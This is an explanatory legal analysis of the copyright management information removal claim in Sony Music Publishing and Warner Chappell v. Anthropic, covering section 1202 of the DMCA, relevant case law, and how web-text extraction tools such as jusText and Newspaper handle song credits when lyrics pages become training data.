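# Copyright management information removal claims in Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell v. Anthropic

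## The lawsuit and the statute behind the $25,000 demand

On 28 August 2026 two of the world's largest music publishers, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music, sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Most of their case concerns copying, but in Count IV the publishers allege that Anthropic removed song titles, songwriters' names and copyright notices from lyrics it used to train Claude. They ask for up to $25,000 for each such violation. US law calls this identifying information copyright management information (CMI) when it accompanies a copy of a work. Section 1202 of the federal copyright statute forbids removing it in certain circumstances.

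Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) seeks up to $25,000 for each violation, the most the statute allows without proof of actual loss. The statutory minimum is $2,500. The publishers reserve the right to claim their actual losses and Anthropic's profits instead, and they also want a permanent injunction and their legal fees. They bring Count IV only against Anthropic, not against Dario Amodei, its chief executive, or Benjamin Mann, a co-founder, who are defendants elsewhere in the suit. The publishers do, however, say Mann was involved in the 2021 discussions about which software should clean the company's web pages.

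### The parties and the other counts

The publishers are 35 companies, 24 on the Sony side and 11 on the Warner side. They earn money by licensing compositions, meaning the music and words of songs, which they own or control. Record labels own the recordings. Lyric websites such as Musixmatch and LyricFind pay for licenses, and the publishers say they typically require such licensees to show the song's title and its writers' names. Their theory in Count IV starts from those licensed pages, where the credits appeared next to the lyrics when a crawler copied them.

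The other three counts are for infringement. In Count I, the publishers accuse all three defendants of using BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading it, to take at least seven million pirated books, including songbooks. In Count II, they allege that Amodei and Mann are responsible for torrenting by others at the company. Count III, against Anthropic alone, covers the remaining copying: scraping lyrics from websites, downloading ready-made datasets, scanning second-hand books, training Claude, and producing lyrics in Claude's responses to users.

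The complaint includes two lists of songs, and which list a count uses affects how much money is at stake. The torrenting counts use Exhibit A, which covers hundreds of works or more. Counts III and IV use Exhibit B, which the publishers describe as covering tens of thousands of compositions. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) singled out that breadth as the notable thing about the suit.

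Anthropic rejects the allegations. In *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*, Hong (2026) reported for Fortune that the company would "defend [itself] robustly". A spokesperson called the case the third from the same lawyers and said it recycled allegations already before the courts. The firm Oppenheim + Zebrak does represent the publishers in both this case and two earlier suits against Anthropic. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright litigation, the new complaint looks quite similar to the second of those suits.

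The company's other argument was fair use, the defence under which some unlicensed copying is not infringement. It cited *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors, in which Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training a language model on books was transformative and fair. This argument addresses Count III directly but Count IV only indirectly, because Alsup ruled on whether Anthropic could copy the text, while Count IV concerns what happened to the names attached to it.

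### What section 1202 forbids

Congress enacted section 1202 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which brought US law into line with two 1996 World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) treaties, the WIPO Copyright Treaty and the WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty. The negotiators had in mind a market in digital files where buyers and licensing systems would rely on ownership data attached to each file, and where anyone could easily delete that data. Article 12 of the Copyright Treaty requires member states to provide remedies against people who knowingly remove electronic rights information, or who distribute works knowing that someone has removed it. The person must also know, or for civil remedies have reasonable grounds to know, that the removal or distribution will help or hide an infringement.

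The American provision follows that design closely. Its subsection (a) deals with false CMI, such as a stranger's name on somebody else's song. Subsection (b) deals with removal, and the publishers rely on two of its three paragraphs:

- Section 1202(b)(1) forbids anyone to intentionally remove or alter CMI without the authority of the copyright owner or the law.
- Section 1202(b)(3) forbids distributing works, or copies of works, while knowing that someone removed or altered their CMI without that authority.

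The treaty's condition reappears at the end of the subsection and applies to both paragraphs. In a civil suit, the defendant must have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement". A plaintiff therefore has to prove two mental states, one about the removal and one about its connection to infringement, which lawyers call the double scienter requirement. Deleting a credit is not unlawful in itself. A singer who trims the songwriters' names off a page of her own songbook to fit her music stand removes CMI on purpose, but she doesn't violate the statute because she has no reason to think that trimming the page will aid or conceal infringement.

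Removing CMI and infringing copyright are separate wrongs, and either can happen without the other. Suppose the owner of a fan site types out all of "Hallelujah", puts Leonard Cohen's name and the copyright notice above it, and posts it without a licence. She has infringed the copyright, but she has removed no CMI, so section 1202(b) does not apply. Suppose instead that a lyrics company, licensed for all its copying and display of the song, deletes Cohen's name and the notice from its pages, with good reason to know that T-shirt printers copy lyrics without permission when no owner is shown. The company has not infringed the copyright, but the deletion can still violate section 1202(b)(1), because the company had grounds to know that it would make other people's infringement easier.

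In Count IV, the publishers allege that Anthropic itself infringed their copyrights and removed the credits, and that it removed them at least partly to hide its own copying.

### What the publishers have to prove

To win on Count IV the publishers must establish several things, and a failure on most of them would sink the claim.

1. **Protected information.** The titles, names and notices are CMI within the meaning of the statute, and they accompanied the copies of the lyrics that Anthropic acquired.
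2. **Removal or alteration without authority.** Part of this is fact: what did Anthropic's software do to the pages? The rest is law, because courts disagree about whether someone who makes a new copy and leaves the credits out has "removed" anything.
3. **Double scienter.** Anthropic acted intentionally, and knew or had reasonable grounds to know that the removal would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement.
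4. **An infringement to help or hide.** If training on lyrics is fair use, Anthropic can argue that there was no infringement in the training for the missing credits to conceal.
5. **Distribution**, for section 1202(b)(3) only. Anthropic passed on lyrics or copies of them, knowing that someone had taken out the CMI without authority.
6. **Injury.** The missing credits did the publishers some concrete harm. Without that they lack standing, the right to bring the claim in a federal court at all.

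The publishers joined the two paragraphs with "and/or" in their pleading, so losing on distribution would leave the section 1202(b)(1) claim in place. If they prove a violation, the court must still decide how many there were. The statute sets damages per violation but does not specify how to count violations when one program processes thousands of lyrics.

### How collected text becomes a language model

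A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from a large amount of example text, which Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music put at billions or trillions of words.

Anthropic discloses that its training data comes from a web crawler called ClaudeBot, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The publishers name two public collections, Common Crawl (a huge archive of web pages) and The Pile (a compilation of smaller datasets), and allege that both contain their lyrics.

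Most of a raw web page is material that developers don't want, such as menus, advertisements, cookie warnings and footers. Engineers run the pages through extraction tools, which keep the main text and discard the rest, before adding the result to the training corpus, the processed text the model will train on. Copyright notices often appear in the footer, so they can be discarded too. The publishers give most of their detail about the extraction step, including internal messages in which Anthropic staff compared tools.

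Next, the developer splits the corpus into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and represents each one as a list of numbers. During training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and its internal numbers are adjusted slightly to make the right answer more likely. Repeating this across the whole corpus gives the model grammar, facts and style. It can also lead to memorization, which means the model can reproduce passages of the training text word for word. A chorus that appears on hundreds of websites is a likely candidate. In the last phase, called fine-tuning, human reviewers and other models rate the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to favor replies that rate well. The text the model generates in response to a user's prompt is called its output.

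The publishers allege that credits went missing at nearly every point on this route, but some of these allegations are stronger than others. The allegation about extraction tools describes a known function of identifiable software. The claim that Anthropic "removes any remaining CMI" while converting text into tokens is harder to follow, since tokenization converts a songwriter's name into tokens like any other word rather than dropping it. The publishers also allege that CMI was removed during torrenting, but they don't explain how downloading a book would remove it, and elsewhere in the complaint they describe the pirated songbooks as containing CMI for each work.

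The publishers also say that Anthropic assembles a new corpus for each Claude model, and they list releases from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. If they are right, the alleged removal happened more than once.

### Two chances to end a claim before trial

A defendant can try to end a claim early by filing a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides, largely without considering evidence, whether they describe a plausible violation of the law. A complaint that merely repeats the words of the statute will fail, but the judge often grants leave to amend, which lets the plaintiff add facts and try again. A dismissal "with prejudice" bars the plaintiff from bringing the claim again.

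Summary judgment comes after discovery, the stage in which each side hands over documents and questions the other's witnesses under oath. Allegations are no longer enough by then, so the judge looks at the evidence and can decide a claim without a trial if no material fact is in real dispute.

In Concord I, the oldest of the music cases against Anthropic, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the CMI claim in March 2025 because the plaintiffs had not specifically alleged that Anthropic removed anything intentionally, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025). The plaintiffs amended the claim, and she let it proceed that October, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case note, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The publishers moved for summary judgment over 499 songs on 23 March 2026, according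 to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), and Anthropic responded with its own motion for summary judgment on 20 April.

Sony and Warner Chappell start from a stronger position than the plaintiffs did in the first Concord complaint, because they can quote internal Anthropic messages that became public through Concord I and *Bartz*. They still make nearly all their allegations about Anthropic "on information and belief", and on several points they say they will find the proof in discovery. The quotations carry considerable weight at the dismissal stage, when the judge must read them in Sony and Warner Chappell's favour. At summary judgment, Anthropic can introduce the rest of the conversation.

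### The other music cases, and the docket since August

Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed the first suit in this series, Concord I, in Nashville in October 2023 over about 500 songs. The case later moved to California. When the publishers learned of Anthropic's torrenting, they tried to add it to that case. Judge Lee refused, so in January 2026 they filed Concord II, over more than 20,000 works. BMG sued in March 2026 over 493 compositions, and Round Hill Music sued on 17 August. Sony and Warner Chappell followed eleven days later. Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* pointed out that the publishing arms of all three major music companies were then in litigation with Anthropic. Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog* describes a later complaint from a music holdings company that also alleges CMI removal.

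Judge Lee had taken over the Sony and Warner Chappell case, No. 5:26-cv-09217, by 9 September, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee relates Sony Music v. Anthropic to Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026). The court's rules let a judge take a new case that is closely related to one she already has. She now oversees all the music suits that the blog lists against Anthropic. Press coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no answer from Anthropic in this case, no motion to dismiss, no stay and no trial schedule, though routine filings often go unreported. She seems unlikely to favor a long stay, since in April she denied Anthropic's request to stay Concord II indefinitely.

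Related cases suggest what comes next. On 16 September, in *Doe v. GitHub*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Lee, upheld the dismissal of CMI claims over an AI coding model. The next day Anthropic brought the ruling to her attention in Concord I. In October it relied on the ruling when it asked her to dismiss BMG's entire CMI claim, as PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) reports; the hearing is on 24 February 2027. The motion did not challenge BMG's claims over copying for training. Anthropic had made a similar choice in Concord II, where it challenged the CMI claim and the claim about Claude's outputs but not the torrenting count, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). Judge Lee has since dismissed claims in Concord II with leave to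 amend, apparently on 4 November, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

If Anthropic keeps to that pattern, Count IV will be among the first parts of the Sony and Warner Chappell suit to face a motion to dismiss. The fair use dispute is proceeding separately. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing in the autumn, the judge in the publishers' case called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute.

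## Which information about a song the law protects

The publishers first have to show that the words allegedly missing from Anthropic's copies were CMI. Section 1202(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17* lists eight kinds of information that qualify:

1. The title of the work and other information identifying it, including what appears in a copyright notice. "Hallelujah" printed above the lyrics is an example.
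2. The author's name and other information identifying the author. For lyrics this means the songwriters.
3. The copyright owner's name and other information identifying the owner, again including what appears in a notice. For songs the owner is often a music publisher.
4. The name of a performer whose performance the work records, such as the singer on a sound recording. Audiovisual works have their own rule.
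5. For an audiovisual work such as a music video, the writers, performers and directors it credits.
6. Terms and conditions for use of the work.
7. Numbers or symbols that refer to any of this information, and links to it.
8. Anything else that the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, prescribes by regulation.

To count as CMI, the information must also be "conveyed in connection with" copies, performances or displays of the work. Leonard Cohen's name is CMI for "Hallelujah" when it appears above a copy of the lyrics, but not in an encyclopedia article about Canadian poets. The definition excludes personal information about a work's users, such as the account name of a fan reading the lyrics.

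In Count IV, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music rely on the first three categories. The publishers claim as CMI their songs' titles, the names of the authors and copyright owners, and other information identifying them, all of which easily fits the statute. Elsewhere in the complaint, they add the performing artist's name to the credits that Anthropic allegedly stripped. Whether that name qualifies is more doubtful. The fourth category doesn't seem to apply, because a page of lyrics doesn't record a performance. The publishers could answer that the singer's name helps identify the work, since many songs share a title and listeners tell them apart by who sang them.

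Count IV doesn't mention the sixth category of CMI, terms and conditions, although *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), a Stanford Law Review note on section 1202 and generative AI, uses a work's license or terms of use as its example of CMI. Two of the publishers' allegations might have supported including it. They say the pirated songbooks typically carry a warning that unauthorized copying is infringement, and they accuse Anthropic of scraping Musixmatch and LyricFind in violation of those sites' terms. A court would still have to decide whether a website's terms govern use of the song or only use of the site.

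### Does the information have to be part of an automated system?

For several years, defendants had a credible argument that ordinary credits were not copyright management information (CMI). It came from *IQ Group, Ltd. v. Wiesner Publishing, LLC*, a 2006 decision by the federal district court in New Jersey. Both companies emailed advertisements to insurance agents. IQ's versions of the ads carried its logo and a link to a web page that, IQ said, contained copyright notices. Two insurers then gave the ads to Wiesner, which deleted the logo and link and sent the ads out again.

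The judge acknowledged that the definition, read literally, would apply wherever an author had attached anything that might refer to his or her name. But he read it to cover only information that functioned as part of an automated system for protecting or managing copyright. IQ's logo and link did not qualify, even though the statute expressly includes links, because to the extent they protected copyright at all, they did so by informing people, who then made their own decisions.

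The judge reasoned partly from trademark law. Customers use a logo to identify who provides a service, and he didn't want copyright law to take over the role of trademark law. The rest of his reasoning came from the history of the statute and would apply to songwriters' credits too. A government working group had drafted section 1202 in 1995, and its report described an "electronic envelope" around a digital work, holding details of its author, owner and permitted uses that electronic licensing systems could use. Congress enacted the draft three years later without significant changes, in the same chapter as section 1201, which forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The judge concluded that the two sections protect parts of the same technology.

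On that reading, Count IV would be at serious risk of failing. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell say that credits matter because consumers want to know who wrote a song, and because songwriters and publishers want the public to know who owns it and that copyright protects it. Those are reasons for informing people, and the publishers don't allege that any licensing software reads the credits.

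Courts disagreed about *IQ Group*. In *Textile Secrets v. Ya-Ya Brand* (2007), a federal court in California took a view similar to *IQ Group*'s, reasoning that CMI must be electronic because the WIPO treaties require protection only for "electronic" rights information. The news agency Agence France-Presse cited *IQ Group* in its defense in *Cable v. Agence France-Presse* (Northern District of Illinois, 2010). The law firm Proskauer's *Logo copyright notice and link on web site constitute copyright management information* (2010) described federal courts as divided on the issue. In another case involving the agency, a New York court held in January 2011 that credits beside a photographer's pictures were CMI whether digital or not, according to IP In Brief's *What Copyright Management Information Does the DMCA Protect?* (2012).

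The first appellate ruling came that June, when the Third Circuit decided *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group LLC* (2011). Peter Murphy had photographed two New Jersey radio hosts for a magazine, which printed his name in small type in the inner margin. Someone at the radio station scanned the picture and posted it online without the credit. The court held that the printed credit was CMI even though it was not part of any automated system.

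The Third Circuit began with the text, which doesn't mention automated systems, and found nothing in section 1201 that limits the definition in section 1202. The judges said the legislative history was consistent with the station's reading but didn't contradict Murphy's, and that they would need an extraordinary showing to depart from clear statutory text. In response to the treaty argument, they said the treaties define rights management information without reference to any medium but require protection only for the electronic kind, and that Congress was free to protect more. The station objected that such a broad definition would let section 1202 displace ordinary copyright law. The court replied that someone who copies an entire work probably won't violate section 1202, because the CMI stays in place.

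*Murphy* binds the federal trial court in New Jersey, where the *IQ Group* rule began, so that court can no longer apply the rule. *Murphy* doesn't bind Judge Lee in California, but the Ninth Circuit didn't ask whether the information belonged to an automated system when it applied the definition in an unpublished 2020 decision about pool supplies. The Fifth Circuit's *Emmerich Newspapers, Incorporated v. Particle Media, Incorporated* (2026), issued the day before the publishers sued, held that even a web address can be CMI if it clearly conveys what the statute requires. Anthropic could still raise the *IQ Group* argument, but it would probably fail.

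### Four places where lyrics appear

A broad definition still leaves the question of which work a piece of information identifies. The answer depends on where the lyrics came from.

The publishers' best example is a licensed lyrics page with "Hallelujah" at the top, Cohen's name below it and a publisher's credit at the end. The title, writer and owner all identify the song, and all are copyright management information (CMI). If Anthropic copied that page and its software dropped the credits, what it dropped was clearly CMI. The publishers wouldn't need to show that every credit was removed, because the statute covers removal of "any" CMI. Removing Cohen's name but keeping the title would satisfy this element.

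It is harder to say whether a copyright notice in a lyrics site's footer is CMI for the songs on the site. Suppose the only notice on a page with the lyrics to "Hallelujah" is a footer that reads "© 2019 Example Lyrics". It names the website's operator, who may well own the site's design and original text but doesn't own the song. The Ninth Circuit's *SellPoolSuppliesOnline.com, LLC v. Ugly Pools Arizona, Inc.* (2020) suggests that such a notice isn't CMI for the song. The defendants' web page displayed the plaintiff's photographs and had a generic copyright notice at the bottom. The court held that the notice was not conveyed in connection with the photographs because it was in a shaded box away from the other content, it didn't say who owned the photographs, and the photographs carried their own markings.

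That part of the ruling concerned false CMI, but the definition is the same for removal. The plaintiff's removal claim also failed, because the deleted text was a fictitious name that did not identify the website's title or the owner or author of its content. The decision is not precedent, and it depended on the layout of one page. A footer that read "Lyrics © Sony Music Publishing" would be much better for the publishers, because it names the owner of the lyrics, even though it sits at the bottom of the page.

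This distinction affects how to read an internal Anthropic message that the publishers cite. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say that Benjamin Mann and a colleague were dissatisfied with one extraction tool because it had left a copyright owner's name and "© 2019" in the footer of a scraped page. The publishers don't say whether the page contained lyrics or whose name was on it. The message may be good evidence of what Anthropic wanted its software to do, but it doesn't prove that the software removed any particular song's CMI.

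A songbook can carry copyright management information (CMI) for both the book and each song in it. The publishers allege that the torrented books included *Best of Taylor Swift Songbook*, which contains "Cruel Summer", and that such books have CMI "attributed to each work". The title page identifies the book, which may have its own copyright as a collection, and a notice under "Cruel Summer" identifies the song. If a program discards the title page but keeps that notice, the song's CMI is still there, and the publishers would have little basis for a claim under section 1202. They would have a much stronger claim if the program dropped the notice, even if it kept the title page and the book was still easy to identify.

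Downloading a songbook leaves both layers of copyright information in place, and the publishers allege that Anthropic still stores the torrented books in their original formats, as full-text digital books. That is close to the Third Circuit's example of a copier who takes everything and leaves the credits in place. The publishers would need evidence that Anthropic later took text out of a songbook without its notices.

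Music video captions are the weakest of the four examples because Anthropic may have had no credits to remove from them. The Pile includes what its creators described as human-written captions for 173,651 YouTube videos, and the publishers say some of those were official music videos and lyric videos of their songs. A caption file may contain only the words being sung. The video may show credits on screen, and the YouTube page may give the song's title and publisher, but neither is in the file.

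The publishers could argue that the people who built the dataset separated the captions from credits shown elsewhere on the page. Someone other than Anthropic would then be responsible for the removal, and Anthropic's liability would depend on what it knew and whether it distributed the copies. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that AI coding tools do not remove CMI when they create new works that never contained it. Captions differ because they can reproduce existing lyrics word for word, but Anthropic would surely stress the similarity between the two. The contents of each caption file also matter, because a file would contain CMI if the captioner had typed "Hallelujah, by Leonard Cohen" during the opening bars.

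### Why evidence about websites in general is not enough

The publishers rely mainly on their licensing practice to connect these rules to tens of thousands of songs. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say that licensees must "typically" show "other important identifying information" besides the title and the songwriters' names. From this they conclude that the lyrics on Musixmatch, LyricFind and other licensed sites came with CMI. This is probably enough detail at the dismissal stage, and the inference is reasonable because a site that ignored its license terms would risk losing the license.

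But a license shows what a page was supposed to display, which may differ from what it displayed when a crawler copied it. The word "typically" allows for exceptions, and the complaint doesn't quote the terms of any license or say that licensees must always name the copyright owner. The publishers date the earliest version of Common Crawl to 2013, so the archive could also hold several versions of the same lyrics page with different credits. Unlicensed sites also post lyrics, and they have no contract with the publishers that requires them to credit anyone.

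To prove removal for a given song, the publishers would need to show that a copy Anthropic acquired carried a title, a writer's name or an owner's name connected to the lyrics, and then compare that copy with the version Anthropic kept for training. Proof that Musixmatch generally credits songwriters would help with the first step, but not for a song that Anthropic got only from captions, or from a fan site whose only notice named the fan site.

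In the pool supplies case, the plaintiff lost its removal claim at summary judgment because the words the defendants had allegedly deleted didn't identify the right person or work. In *Emmerich*, a newspaper publisher complained that a news app had removed its web addresses, and the Fifth Circuit left the facts for the trial court to examine. Under the Fifth Circuit's test, an address that spelled out the newspaper and the headline might qualify as CMI, but a string of numbers presumably wouldn't. Some lyrics sites may put the artist and song title in their addresses, which could give the music publishers another kind of CMI, though the publishers don't mention web addresses in Count IV.

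Some of the evidence should be easy to get because Common Crawl is public. The publishers can look up pages for the songs on their list and see which credits the crawler captured, but they would still have to show that Anthropic used those captures. For pages that Anthropic's own crawler collected, they will need Anthropic's records, and a useful comparison of the pages before and after cleaning may depend on whether the company kept the raw versions.

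## How credits are lost when web pages become training text

A lyrics page passes through several programs before a model trains on it. Most of the lost credits probably disappear when an extraction tool separates the main text from the rest of the page. Which credits are lost depends on the tool and on how the page is built. A title directly above the lyrics may survive, but a copyright notice at the foot of the page rarely does. The publishers haven't yet shown what any tool did to a page of their lyrics.

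### From a crawler to a training corpus

A crawler requests a page from a website and saves the HTML code it receives. The code contains the text a reader sees, along with tags that mark headings, paragraphs and links, and it normally still includes all the credits. A developer can instead download pages from Common Crawl, which offers them mainly as WARC files, which hold the original code, or WET files, which hold plain text without the tags but with most menus and footers still in place. The difference matters for Count IV because Newspaper and similar tools need the tags. If Anthropic started from WET files, some other program must have removed any missing credits.

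After extraction, developers filter the text. Some rules reject a whole page, perhaps for offensive language or a low score from a program that rates writing quality. Rejecting a page removes the lyrics along with the credits, so it leaves no uncredited copy of the song. Other rules work line by line and can separate lyrics from credits. When Google built C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, it kept only lines ending in a punctuation mark. That rule would delete most titles and songwriters' names, but also most lyrics.

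Developers also remove duplicates. If forty websites post the same song, a program that compares whole pages may keep just one, along with whatever credits that page shows. A program that compares paragraphs is more likely to remove copyright notices. A lyrics site repeats the same footer on thousands of pages, so the program deletes the footer as a duplicate and keeps the lyrics. Universal, Concord and ABKCO's complaint in Concord II lists deduplication as part of Anthropic's cleaning, but attributes the missing CMI to extraction tools.

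Tokenization, the last step before training, does not by itself delete credits. Looking up the tokens in the tokenizer's table turns them back into the same words. Some tokenizers standardize spacing or accents, but a tokenizer would delete notices only if an engineer added a rule to do so.

The publishers nevertheless allege that Anthropic removed any leftover CMI at this step, which they call encoding. The January 2026 complaint in Concord II describes tokenization without alleging that it removed anything. BMG added the allegation in March, on information and belief, and Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music repeated it in August. Neither complaint explains how the removal would work.

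### How extraction tools choose the main text

Jan Pomikálek created jusText as a doctoral student at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, to help linguists collect text from the web. The program cuts a page into blocks, such as paragraphs, headings and table cells, and measures each one in three ways:

- Link density is the share of a block's characters that are inside links. By default, jusText drops a block if the share is above 20%, which gets rid of most menus.
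- Block length decides how much jusText can conclude from the block alone. It treats anything under 70 characters as too short to judge without looking at the neighboring blocks.
- Stopword density is the share of very common words, such as "the", "of" and "you". Sentences are full of them and lists of products are not. A block of more than 200 characters with at least 32% stopwords counts as good text, while one of 70 characters or more with under 30% is dropped.

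The program then returns to the short blocks, keeping those between two good blocks and removing those between two bad ones. It is more lenient with headings, and usually keeps them if good text follows within about 200 characters. The standard published version of jusText also has a rule for copyright notices, which drops any block containing the © sign.

Newspaper was built for news articles and depends much more on page structure. It first deletes parts of the page whose labels in the code include words such as "footer", "footnote" or "byline". It then counts the stopwords in each remaining paragraph and adds the count to the score of the section containing it. Newspaper treats the section with the highest score as the article, so it usually keeps credits inside that section and removes those outside it.

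Newspaper also looks for the title and the author's name and returns them in separate fields. Developers lose those fields if they save only the article text, but they can also save the fields and add them back to the text. So proof that Anthropic used Newspaper wouldn't by itself prove that the training corpus lacked titles and names.

Readability started as a way to make cluttered web pages easier to read, and Firefox's reader view uses a version of it. It scores sections much as Newspaper does, but adds points for commas and longer paragraphs and subtracts them for links. Dragnet uses machine learning. Its developers trained it on pages where people had marked the main content, and it recognizes similar content elsewhere using text density, link density and the labels in the code. The publishers say that Dragnet separates lyrics from footers and copyright notices. That fairly describes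 its purpose, but programs of this kind sometimes keep a footer or drop part of the main content.

### One lyrics page through two tools

In an invented example, Ana Whitlock wrote the song "Harbour Road", and Example Songs owns it. A lyrics site shows the title as a heading, with "Written by Ana Whitlock" beneath it in a part of the page the designer labelled "byline". A separate section below contains two verses of about 250 characters each and ends with the line "Lyrics © Example Songs". The page footer reads "© 2019 Example Lyrics".

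With their default settings, the two tools should treat the credits like this:

| Credit on the page | jusText | Newspaper's article text |
|---|---|---|
| "Harbour Road" (heading) | Kept, because a verse follows closely | Dropped, but saved in the title field |
| "Written by Ana Whitlock" | Kept, because it sits between a good heading and a verse | Dropped because of the "byline" label, though it may appear in the author field |
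| "Lyrics © Example Songs" | Dropped because of the © sign | Kept, because it is in the same section as the verses |
| "© 2019 Example Lyrics" (footer) | Dropped | Dropped |

Newspaper and jusText remove different parts of the song's CMI. The only credit both remove is the website's own footer, which probably isn't CMI for the song. On this page, jusText deletes the song owner's notice and Newspaper keeps it, even though the publishers describe jusText as the less thorough remover.

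Small changes to the page change which text these tools keep. If the site turns Whitlock's name into a link to her other songs, jusText drops that line because more than half of its characters are now inside a link. If the designer moves the heading into the same section as the verses, Newspaper keeps the title. jusText would also drop lyrics such as a long chorus of "na na na" because they contain too few stopwords.

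This makes it hard to say that Anthropic's software removed the credits from every song on the publishers' list, but proof may not require tens of thousands of separate tests. Large lyrics sites generate their pages from templates, so one layout may cover a whole catalog for years. If an extraction tool drops the songwriter's name from one such page, it will probably drop it from most pages with the same template.

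### What Anthropic staff discussed in 2021

The publishers allege that in May 2021, a few months after Anthropic's founding, Benjamin Mann, his co-founder Jared Kaplan and other senior staff compared Newspaper, Readability and jusText. The publishers say Mann and Kaplan rejected jusText in June because it left too much "useless junk" in the text. They conclude from this and one example page that Anthropic chose Newspaper because it was better at removing CMI.

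Concord II gives a fuller account, in which a member of the technical staff sent Mann and Kaplan a web page that jusText had processed. jusText had left the page's footnotes, the copyright owner's name and a "© 2019" notice in the text. Another tool, Newspaper, had removed all three, which someone considered "a significant improvement".

The footnotes are awkward for the publishers because lyrics pages seldom have any, so the example may well have come from an article or a report. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music leave the footnotes out of their version and say that Newspaper "reliably removed footers, copyright owner names, and copyright notices". One page isn't enough to show that the tool did this reliably. The two companies also attribute the praise for Newspaper to the co-founders, while the Concord II plaintiffs don't say whose words they were.

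Anthropic used the phrase "useless junk", which the publishers interpret as meaning copyright notices. The staff may have been thinking mainly of menus, advertisements and cookie warnings. Their reasons for wanting the junk removed are relevant to what Anthropic knew. According to the publishers, staff had also seen Newspaper remove a copyright notice from a page before the company adopted the tool, which is more relevant to whether notices were removed.

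However, Concord II also quotes Mann as hoping that the "model will learn to ignore the boilerplate". A model can learn to ignore boilerplate only if some of it remains in the training text. Mann may have meant whatever an extraction tool missed, but the remark does not fit well with a plan to remove every notice. The August complaint quotes only the word "boilerplate" from this remark.

Standard jusText should have discarded any block containing the © sign, yet jusText left "© 2019" on the example page. Anthropic may have been running a modified version, or the notice may have been written some other way on the original page. Anyone with that page could check this in a few minutes by running both tools on it.

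There is less public evidence for the messages than the number of citations suggests. For the "© 2019" example, the publishers cite Judge Lee's October 2025 ruling in Concord I, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Judge Lee was summarizing the earlier plaintiffs' allegations and made no finding that the exchange took place. Anthropic did not dispute intentional removal in that motion, though it remained free to contest the facts later. For "useless junk", the publishers and BMG cite the same paragraph of a separate filing in Concord I.

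Deposition transcripts from Concord I may contain better evidence, if the lawyers asked about jusText. The plaintiffs questioned Mann and Kaplan under oath on 21 November 2025, according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding Renewed Request for Deposition of Dario Amodei* (2025). Mann was also the main witness Anthropic put forward to speak for the company.

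Summary judgment in the Concord case may not reveal how credits were lost. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) seeks a ruling on infringement and fair use, but not on the CMI claim. The motion does help show that lyrics were in the training corpus, which has to be established before removal. The plaintiffs say Anthropic "admittedly" copied their lyrics as training input, so Anthropic may not seriously contest this. However, the 499 songs in that motion belong to other publishers, and Sony and Warner Chappell must still prove that their own lyrics were in the corpus.

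### What happened to Common Crawl and The Pile

The publishers' clearest way to prove that Anthropic itself removed credits is through Common Crawl. They allege that Anthropic ran extraction tools on Common Crawl data. To show that the data included Musixmatch and LyricFind pages, they cite a 2023 Washington Post investigation of C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl. The investigation is reasonable evidence that a crawler visited those sites, but Anthropic may have used different crawls and filters from the ones used for C4.

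In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which the publishers cite, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic reported that heavily filtered Common Crawl data made up about 55% of the natural-language text they used for training. The paper came out in December 2021, six months after the alleged decision against jusText, so it is plausible that the staff were choosing a tool for this dataset. However, the paper's models were research models that predate the first public Claude.

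The allegations about The Pile are harder to reconcile. The publishers say its creators had already removed copyright notices and ownership information, and that Anthropic then ran extraction tools on it to remove CMI. But the creators distributed The Pile as plain text, so an extraction tool such as Newspaper would have had no HTML tags to read. Anthropic also could not have removed any credits that the creators had already removed.

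The publishers also connect tools like Newspaper and Dragnet to the wrong parts of The Pile. They say their songs are in Books3, a collection of pirated books, and in the YouTube captions. Neither component consists of web pages, so these tools had no obvious role in preparing them.

The web pages are in other components. Leo Gao and colleagues (2020), who created the dataset, wrote in *The Pile* that they used jusText for their Common Crawl pages and Newspaper for a collection of pages linked from Reddit, and that Dragnet was among the alternatives they considered. jusText is the tool that Anthropic allegedly rejected for leaving too much behind. Because the dataset has circulated publicly, the publishers could repair this part of their case by searching those two components for lyrics pages.

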